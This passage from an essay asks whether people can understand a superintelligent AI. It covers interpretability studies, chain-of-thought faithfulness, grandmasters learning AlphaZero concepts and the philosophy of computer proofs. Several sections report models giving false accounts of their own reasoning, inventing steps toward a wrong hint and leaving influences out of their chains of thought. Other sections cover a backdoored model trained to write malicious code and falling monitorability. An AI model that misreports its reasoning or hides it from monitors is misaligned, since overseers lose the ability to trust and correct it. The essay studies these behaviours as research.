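The network does the same with 113 numbers, but it doesn't put neighbouring numbers side by side. On one of its circles, going up by one means moving 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. The number 50 is then at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. The first identity gives:

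0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) ≈ 0.79

This is the cosine of 38.2 degrees, which is where 17 lies on that circle.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point, so a perfect match gets 1. One circle isn't enough to pick out the answer, because 25 happens to lie only about 3 degrees from 17. The network uses five circles with different step sizes and adds up the scores. Here are the scores of 17 and 25 if all the circles count equally, though in the real network some count more than others:

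| Step size, in 113ths of a turn | Score of 17 | Score of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

A person would instead add 50 and 80 to get 130, then subtract 113. But anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the network's method and predict what would happen if part of it were missing. Without the second circle, for example, the score for 25 would be much closer to the score for 17, the correct answer.

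Nanda and colleagues tested their account with what-if questions of this kind. Removing any of the five circles from the network's outputs made its errors much larger, while removing everything else made them smaller. A formula using only the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the outputs. Replacing the network's outputs with the formula's cut the measured error on modular addition to about a fifth of what it had been.

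It also showed them that the circles began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the network did well on new pairs. They couldn't have seen this from the answers, because the network's results improved suddenly only later, as the memorised answers faded from the weights.

### How complete the analysis is

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the network's method as "completely understandable". That is a fair description of the method, but the method doesn't account for everything in the network. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 79 didn't fit the paper's explanation well, and about 5% of the variation in the outputs remained unexplained.

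Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named the method above the "Clock" and found that some networks do the same task with a different method, which they named the "Pizza". They also showed that one network can run several methods in parallel, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls the Pizza unfamiliar but interpretable, and adds that researchers have explained these methods better than they have explained how training produces them. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) avoided some of the difficulty by using a simpler network, whose weights people can calculate with a formula.

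A child can do modular addition with a clock face, yet more than two years after the first analysis of networks that do it, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposed a new account of what they have in common. These papers disagree about how much each account covers, but none suggests that people can't understand what the networks do.

The network is opaque by Durán and Formanek's definition, because someone checking its arithmetic for all 12,769 pairs at one multiplication a second would need roughly a century. But it is close to transparent by Beisbart's definition, which makes it a counterexample to the idea that humans can't understand a method no human would have thought of. The network is very small, however, with about 227,000 weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a modest language model by current standards, has about 35,000 times as many.

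### Tracing an answer through a large model

Researchers can't read a language model by finding out what each unit does, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept is spread over many units. To separate the concepts, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) builds a second network that imitates parts of the model. This network has far more units, called features, and only a few are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".

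In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, using 30 million features. For a given prompt, they recorded which features were active and how strongly each one raised or lowered the others. They drew this as an attribution graph, a diagram that leads from the words of the prompt to the model's next word. To make the graph readable, they removed the weakest connections and grouped features with similar meanings.

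In one example, the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Because a model might have memorised the answer, they tested whether the Texas step mattered by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating the California ones. The model then answered Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as two-step reasoning.

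The researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they said, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs are built from an imitation of the model, and they represent the differences between the two as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also doesn't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words at each step. In one example, which asked for the opposite of a French word, an important interaction worked by changing which earlier words the model drew on, so the graph didn't show it.

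Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) reports that people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. Each graph explains one word of output. The tools have improved since then, but at three hours a word, explaining every word of the 166-page manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem would take about 200,000 hours, or 100 years of full-time work. A reader wouldn't need every word explained, but would have to know which words mattered.

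### The sum that the model explained wrongly

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used several paths at once. One estimated that the answer was near 92. Another dealt only with the last digits, and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

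The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly gave plausible reasons for choosing a pair of stockings.

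The explanation about carrying the 1 gives a sound reason to believe that the answer is 95, and a child who reads it will understand why. But it would mislead anyone trying to predict when the model is likely to go wrong. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. The model might get 85 because its estimate was too low, and reminding it to carry the 1 would then be advice about a step it didn't use.

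Later work suggests that the small network's circles have a counterpart in larger models. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers on several circles at once. One circle records whether a number is odd or even, and another records its last digit. The same part works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

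To show that the model uses these circles, Goodfire's researchers changed them and watched the month change. They had to make the circles many times stronger than normal, and they describe their account as "compelling, but incomplete". They say they wouldn't have found the mechanism without earlier work on how models represent numbers. This is encouraging because it means that an idea learned from one network can make the next one easier to understand.

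### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a newer method, the Jacobian lens, for finding concepts that a model could mention but hasn't. The researchers built the lens by measuring how small changes in a model's activations would affect the words it produced later, and averaging the results over a thousand texts. This gave them a pattern of activations for every word in the model's vocabulary. When the pattern for "spider" is strong, the model is more disposed to write "spider" later, though it may never do so.

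In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" showed up in the lens, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 questions that required an unstated middle step. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on each of two larger models. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 as the computation moved through the layers.

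The patterns never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and typically about 25 are active at a time. Even so, they can matter more to the answer than the rest of the activations. For another 90 questions, the researchers split the representation of each middle step into a part that the lens could read and a much larger part that it couldn't. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the unreadable part. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the unreadable part from affecting the readable part.

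So the lens captures much of what the model uses to combine facts, but much less of what it does routinely. In one test, the researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish, using information about the language that the swap hadn't changed.

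The model also ended lines of text at about the right width, so it must have kept track of their length somehow, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long a line was. What the lens shows therefore depends partly on what someone asks the model to do. A mathematician who got a proof from a superintelligence might find some of the proof's steps in the lens only if she knew to ask about them.

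The lens can help find things a model leaves out of its answers. It showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, though *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

The standard lens's most serious limitation for reading a superintelligence is that it only returns single words or pieces of words from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues suggest ways to extend it to phrases. But if a machine used a concept that no human language has a word for, the lens might show several loosely related words or nothing at all. Researchers have extracted such concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by other means, then had to find out whether people could learn them.

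### Chains of thought as a second window

A person can read several pages of a model's chain of thought in the time it takes to understand one attribution graph. Whether the chain of thought is worth reading depends on how faithfully it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning sometimes matches its internal computation and sometimes doesn't. When the model had to work out the square root of 0.64, it wrote down its steps, and the researchers found features for the same steps in its activations. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When they gave it a wrong hint about the answer to a hard problem, it worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that would lead there, which a reader who saw only the text would have had no reason to suspect.

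In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Those are low figures, but a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. A long calculation is harder to do that way, because a model can do only so much between one word and the next. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this in 2026 when they suppressed the patterns that the lens reads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then did much worse at school mathematics problems when it had to answer at once. With the patterns still suppressed, it did considerably better when it could write out its working than when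 it couldn't. The researchers concluded that the written steps carried information that the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

If that is right, a chain of thought should be most informative about reasoning that is too long for a model to do without writing it down. It would be least informative about simple influences, such as a hint or a tendency to please the user, which may matter more to someone worried about deception. The amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down also grows as models become more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its chain of thought was less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

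A faithful chain of thought is good evidence of how a machine reasoned, but even a perfectly faithful one could be too long or too difficult for people to follow, like the record of the work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Using machines to interpret machines

Labelling all 30 million features that Lindsey and colleagues used would take one person 250 years of full-time work, at one minute each. Anthropic accepts that researchers will need better methods for the long chains of thought that models now produce, perhaps with help from AI. An AI system could label the features, draw the graphs and report only what matters.

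In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, responded to, based on texts that activated it. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and the researchers compared its predictions with the real activations. Only about 1,000 neurons got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The test was hard because single neurons often respond to several things.

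Somebody has to check the interpreter, because its explanations are outputs of another neural network and could be as unreliable as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its own addition. A third machine could check the interpreter, but someone would then have to check that machine too.

People can test many explanations without trusting whoever wrote them, which makes the regress less serious. Suppose an interpreter reports that a model represents a spider before answering 8 when asked how many legs an animal has. A researcher can replace that representation with one of an ant and see whether the answer becomes 6. She doesn't need to understand how the interpreter found the spider representation. The prediction could still come true by luck or for a different reason, but a series of varied and surprising correct predictions would be hard to explain that way.

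Omissions are much harder to catch. An interpreter might report nine true things about a superintelligence's plan and leave out the tenth, and all nine would pass their tests. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no signs of danger in their own graphs should be only a "very modest update" towards thinking the model was safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed something. An AI interpreter with better tools could miss less, but people would struggle to establish how much less. They could hide known mechanisms in test models and count how many the interpreter found, although a superintelligence might contain mechanisms unlike any they had thought to plant. They could also have a second AI look for what the first had left out, as in proposals to have AI systems debate each other.

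Even if the interpreter works well, people might not be able to use its results. For example, it might find that a superintelligence designs batteries using a quantity that chemists have never defined. It could pinpoint the quantity in the activations and predict how the design would change if the quantity were larger. Engineers could test those predictions one by one, but they would have to learn what the quantity was before they could make their own.

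## Whether a machine's new concepts can be taught to people

If a superintelligence designed batteries around a quantity no chemist had defined, engineers could try to learn it, and researchers could measure how well they did. According to Premise 4, the engineers would fail with some solutions however long they tried. No finite experiment could prove this, but the premise becomes less plausible if people keep learning the concepts of machines that already outplay them, and more plausible if they keep failing. Most of the evidence so far comes from chess and Go.

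### Concepts that only a machine has

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) represents human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. H contains what humans know and the abilities this gives them, and M contains the same for a machine. The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both know. Machine-unique concepts are those in M − H, which contains what the machine knows and humans don't.

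H grows whenever somebody learns something, so a concept can stop being machine-unique. In these terms, premise 4 is that some concepts in M − H can never enter H.

The usual example of something in M − H is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which by convention gave the opponent too much territory along the side. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there.

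That figure shows that the move was unusual, not that it was hard to understand. AlphaGo gave about the same odds to a move that Lee found in the fourth game, which he won. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, write that people have yet to understand the general concept behind move 37. Commentators can explain that the stone mainly strengthened AlphaGo's position towards the centre. But a player who understood the concept would also recognise other positions that call for this kind of move, and nobody can test that with a single example.

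### Finding a concept that has no name

Schut and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts with many examples. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search uses the network to explore possible continuations.

The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, when it was already very strong. They compared the final version with a slightly weaker, earlier one and kept the positions where the two chose different moves. For each position, they took AlphaZero's chosen line of play and several lines that its search had rated clearly worse, then recorded the network's activations after every move in each line.

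Next they looked for a vector, here a list of weights with one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score, and the score had to be higher along the chosen line than along the worse ones. Suppose the network had only four activations:

| | Chosen line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| After the first move | 3, 7, 2, 5 | 4, 4, 6, 5 |
| After the second move | 6, 8, 1, 2 | 1, 5, 1, 9 |

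Only the second number is higher in the chosen line both times. The vector (0, 1, 0, 0) therefore separates the two lines, with scores of 7 against 4 and 8 against 5. The researchers mainly used a layer with 16,384 activations, and they looked for a sparse vector, in which most weights are zero. This keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. For plans that prevent something, they required the chosen line to score lower instead.

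Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept a vector represented. For each vector, they collected other positions in which it separated AlphaZero's choice from a worse line. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero to copy the final version's moves in some of these positions, then tested it on the rest. In the examples they report, networks trained on a concept's positions improved much more than networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

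The second filter scored each concept for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games, and worked out which patterns of activation each set could produce. They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from each set of patterns, and kept the concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the better match.

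This is a reasonable test of whether an idea appears in human games, but it uses AlphaZero's network to represent those games. A grandmaster might know an idea that nobody played in the sample, or have a concept that the network doesn't represent. So the novelty score is only indirect evidence about what is in H.

### What four grandmasters learned

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have held world titles.

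Each player worked at home on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first spent two hours looking for the best moves, then an hour studying AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or gave them any explanation in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reason for it.

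| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on 8, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which measures how much the average is likely to vary by chance. That figure can't be right if it refers to the spread across the 13 concepts, because eight gains and two losses with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The result is still encouraging, but less certain than it looks. If the score on each of the ten concepts that showed a change had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about one time in 18.

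The study also had no control group. No players solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's lines in between, and none studied lines from random positions instead, though the researchers had made that comparison for the student networks. After an hour of studying AlphaZero's odd-looking moves, players may simply be more willing to try such moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think top players are less open to this priming because they constantly look for unobvious ideas. That is only partly reassuring, since these players had just learned that their natural choice was wrong about three times in four.

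Other factors may have limited the scores. In the last phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. They also had only one hour to learn from a program that had played a vast number of games.

The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then went back to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. The grandmaster missed the idea, but after seeing AlphaZero's lines could explain why provoking the pawn was clever, how it spoiled one of Black's plans and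 how it gave White a target. That comes close to answering a what-if question. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

It is less clear that the player had learned AlphaZero's concept. Chess players have long known about provoking weaknesses, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. They suggest that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in positions where people wouldn't consider them, because human players give more weight to keeping their pieces and protecting their king. The grandmasters may therefore have learned when to break rules they already knew. That is valuable, but it is close to what people already knew, and a superintelligence's concepts might be much further from it.

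One grandmaster failed to learn the concept of gaining space rather than winning back lost pieces. This player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues say that the concept may be inherently difficult and need more examples. Failing to learn a concept in an hour is very weak evidence that someone could never learn it.

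### The concepts that were filtered out

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty score removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. This doesn't show that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable.

As both versions of the study word it, the 97.6% loss came from applying the rule for choosing a student, before any teaching began. The student had to be the latest version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, so that it could play chess but not use the concept. Presumably most concepts had no suitable student partly because the versions the researchers tried already played too many of the right moves. There must be another reason too, since a version from early enough in training would play very few of them. Schut and colleagues don't report how many concepts a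 student was taught but failed to learn.

The study leaves open what share of AlphaZero's concepts can't be taught, which is the subject of premise 4. It was designed to find teachable concepts, and any others would have been filtered out before a grandmaster saw them. Its test of teachability also used a student with the same structure as the teacher. Such a student might easily learn something that no person could, or fail to learn something that a good human teacher could explain in a sentence. The method also finds only concepts that a single sparse vector can represent.

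The study shows, if its small result holds up, that people can learn some machine-unique concepts. That rules out the simplest argument for premise 4, which is that people couldn't learn these concepts because no person had ever thought of them.

### Go players after AlphaGo

In 2017, the world's top Go player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a stronger version of AlphaGo. Afterwards he said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Programs of similar strength soon became available to everyone, and thousands of players began to study with them.

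*Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite players, reports that Choi and colleagues found the quality of individual moves had been fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two percentage points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

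The Go research also has something like a control group, which the chess study lacked. Players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players outside the army did. This makes it unlikely that Go players were getting better anyway.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They found that players made more new moves after superhuman programs arrived, and that new moves were more closely associated with good play than before. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* calls the increase in opening innovation from 2018 to 2021 remarkable.

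But better moves don't prove better understanding. Opening positions recur, so a player can memorise a program's recommended moves without understanding them. The increase in new moves doesn't prove better understanding either, because a move that is new to recorded games may have come from the player's preparation with a computer. A stricter test would use positions that the players couldn't have prepared.

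The programs also remain far ahead of people. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, no human has passed 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A player 1,285 points behind would expect to score about one point in 1,600 games. Some of that gap comes from how many positions the program can search, which people can't be taught to match, so the gap doesn't measure how much of M − H people have yet to learn.

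### Teaching experiments with a comparison group

In 1988, Donald Michie, who had studied why chess masters couldn't learn from endgame tables, proposed three standards for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if it gets better with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if that statement also makes people better at the task than they would be after studying the data alone. Testing this requires a control group that studies only the data, which the AlphaZero study didn't have.

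Stephen Muggleton and colleagues (2018) tested Metagol, a program that learns rules and writes them in logic. Their volunteers couldn't use examples to work out one rule about how things were related, but could apply it correctly once they saw Metagol's definition. This supports the distinction between discovering an idea and following it.

Later experiments were less encouraging. In 2021, Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether machine-written rules helped people learn a simple two-player game. A rule helped if it was short enough to learn and took less mental effort than working out the move unaided. People who received rules that didn't meet both conditions did significantly worse than people who learned by themselves. In 2025, Ai and colleagues had language models turn such rules into ordinary English. Evaluators preferred the results to earlier explanations, but volunteers who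 read them did no better at the tasks, so how good an explanation seems, like the feeling of understanding, is a poor guide to what a reader can do afterwards. The explanations may have been too long for fairly simple problems.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, in which 1,155 people chose ten moves through a network where each link raised or lowered their score. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid early losses, so few would find this strategy.

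The researchers divided the participants into 30 populations of five generations, with eight players in each generation. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had already learned the best strategy. People in later generations picked a player from the previous generation, then watched and copied that player's moves. They then solved new networks, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a path.

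Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, only one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In all 15 populations that began with machines, people used it in the first generation after the machines. In 9 of the 15, it lasted through every later generation, although those people learned only from other people. When asked how they had approached the task, 30% to 50% of players in the populations that began with machines also described the strategy, compared with almost none in the human-only populations. They had worked it out by watching moves, since nobody passed on the written descriptions.

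This is strong evidence that people can learn something from a machine that they would hardly ever have discovered themselves, and can preserve it without the machine. But accepting a loss now for a larger gain later is a familiar idea, as in paying for an education, so it was unique to the machine only within this task. Even though the idea is simple, the strategy died out in 6 of the 15 populations.

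### Do all capable minds arrive at the same concepts?

Premise 4 would be much less plausible if minds that study the same world tended to form the same concepts. AlphaZero is a good test because it had no human examples to imitate. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained simple formulas to predict human chess concepts from its activations. The formulas recovered many of these concepts, at least in part, including whether a player is in check and whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. AlphaZero had apparently learned much of what people know about chess.

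The match between AlphaZero's activations and the concept of threats used by Stockfish, a conventional chess program, rose during training and then fell as AlphaZero became stronger. The same happened with the value of the pieces in the later layers. These are only correlations, and AlphaZero may not use a concept to choose its moves even if a formula can read that concept from its activations. But they fit a prediction by Hewitt and colleagues that machines become more like people as they approach human ability and less like them as they surpass it.

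The best-known case for convergence is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggest that neural networks approach the same model of the world as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like different shadows of one reality, which good enough networks should be able to infer from either.

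Huh and colleagues' test used about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image network treated as most similar, then the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar to the picture's caption. The score was the average overlap between the two lists. Larger and better language models scored higher, but the best score was about 0.16, meaning the lists shared one or two items out of ten on average. By chance, they would share about one item in every ten comparisons. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 is a strong match with some noise or a weak match with a great deal still to explain.

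Later tests have had mixed results. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) showed that a program could learn to translate between the internal codes of different text networks without seeing any text in both codes, which would be very hard if the codes had no common structure. Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with network size for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, networks still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours, but most of the apparent agreement on the overall arrangement disappeared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with far more items and found much weaker agreement, which suggests that the networks share broad categories such as dogs and cars but differ on the details.

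These networks also learned from text that people wrote and pictures that people took, so some of their agreement may come from us. If the most capable networks resemble one another most, they may all be approaching concepts that people don't have. Even complete convergence between machines would count against premise 4 only if human minds were approaching the same concepts, or could at least learn them.

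### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues think people will need new words to understand AI. When researchers find something in a network that resembles a human concept, they usually give it the human name and then forget that the two may differ. A well-known example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version its own name, such as "sentiment" with a small M, as a reminder that nobody yet knows how it differs from the human concept.

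A useful new word also has to be at the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever come up, whereas "thing" applies to everything and conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues place an exact description of a network's arithmetic at the too-detailed extreme and a test of only its answers at the too-general one.

They also consider the objection that existing words are enough, because people can always combine them to describe a new idea. They accept that this may be possible, but compare it to managing without the word "house". Somebody could describe a house every time, but would find it much harder to build on the idea and arrive at "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but their concession counts against premise 4. If every machine concept can be described in existing words, however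 many it takes, then the obstacle is the length of the description rather than a missing ability.

In their trials, they added words to a language model's vocabulary by training a new entry for each word and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Two of the words taught the model human ideas about the length and variety of its answers. A third stood for what the model itself treats as a good answer, and people could study the answers this word produced to learn what the model was favouring. In a follow-up study, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain their new words in plain English. Some of the explanations contained what they call "machine-only synonyms", which changed the model's behaviour in the same way as the new word but seemed to people to be unrelated to it.

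Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a new word works only for concepts just beyond what its users already understand. The grandmasters learned from examples without new words, though a word might have helped them discuss what they had learned. To learn a concept far beyond what they understand, people would need a series of intermediate concepts, each close enough to the last to be learnable. Mathematics students learn this way over many years, but nobody has tried it with a long series of machine-unique concepts.

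### Could a concept be completely untranslatable?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that a wholly alien way of thinking makes no sense. In outline, his argument is this:

1. A set of concepts belongs to a language, so two sets are completely different only if neither language can be translated into the other.
2. We have no reason to count sounds or marks as a language unless we can interpret them.
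3. To interpret speakers at all, we have to assume that they are right about most things by our own standards. Otherwise we couldn't tell what any of their sentences were about.

Therefore nothing could show us that a language was wholly untranslatable, and we have no clear idea of what such a language would be.

Davidson rejected the idea that an alien language could be largely true but untranslatable, because he thought we don't understand what it is for a sentence to be true apart from translation. We can say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, but only because we know what the German sentence means.

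Nagel thinks this confuses what exists with what we can conceive of. He imagines a species of permanent nine-year-olds, one of whom might say that there are truths none of them could ever understand. She would be right, though she couldn't give an example. To make the claim, she would need only the general idea of a truth, which she already has.

AlphaZero makes Davidson's second step look doubtful, at least for machines. Its results were good evidence that it had learned things about chess that people didn't know, long before anyone interpreted its activations. Davidson could reply that we recognise its wins as wins only because it shares our board, our rules and the aim of checkmate. That reply has some force, and the same common ground let the grandmasters learn from its moves. A superintelligence that designed batteries for people would share with them at least the problem it was solving.

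But Davidson argued against the possibility of a complete failure of translation, and premise 4 requires only a few solutions that people can't understand. He allowed for smaller differences as long as there is a background of agreement. A machine could easily discuss batteries, the weather and the rules of chess with us and still use one concept that nobody managed to learn.

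## Proofs that are checked but not understood

Someone who can't grasp AlphaZero's ideas can still see that it has won the game. This counts against the claim, often made by people who accept the argument for a lasting gap, that we can't verify what we don't understand. Mathematics is a harder test because a theorem can cover infinitely many cases, which nobody can check one by one. Mathematicians have argued for fifty years about proofs that no person can read in full.

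### The four-colour theorem and the Martians

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976 with over a thousand hours of computer time.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. Such a map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, you could leave that country blank, colour the rest with four colours, and then give it the colour that none of its neighbours has. They assembled nearly 2,000 more complicated arrangements that, for similar reasons, the smallest map can't contain. They also showed that it would have to contain at least one of them, so no such map exists. Anyone can follow this outline in a few minutes, but a computer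 had to confirm that each arrangement could be ruled out, and nobody could do that by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, unlike earlier proofs, was not surveyable. A mathematician can go through all of a surveyable proof and confirm it for herself, but nobody can do this with the computer's part of the four-color proof. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying partly on an experiment and had changed what they meant by a proof.

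Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians and a genius among them called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then starts writing that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it himself. The others can reconstruct only some of these results, but his prestige is so great that they accept them all, and "Simon says" becomes a standard justification. Tymoczko didn't think this was legitimate mathematics. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, except that we have independent evidence that computers are reliable.

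A superintelligence would be more like Simon than like Appel and Haken's computer. Appel and Haken worked out the method themselves and used the computer for the routine calculations, whereas Simon also comes up with the ideas.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability concerns how people find out whether something is a proof, not what makes it one. On this view, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs but don't change what a proof is. The theorem's history supports him. Alfred Kempe published a short proof in 1879 that any mathematician could survey, yet eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake in it. Neil Robertson and colleagues, who published a simpler computer proof in 1997, wrote that as far as they knew, nobody had fully checked the part of Appel and Haken's proof that was meant to be checked by hand.

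In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge argued that a mathematician can learn a theorem from a computer without treating its output as experimental evidence. He held that we are entitled to accept an intelligible message that presents something as true unless we have a reason not to, because such messages normally depend on a rational source. In his view, the mathematician's eyesight lets her read the printout, just as it lets her read a proof in a book, but it isn't part of the justification in either case.

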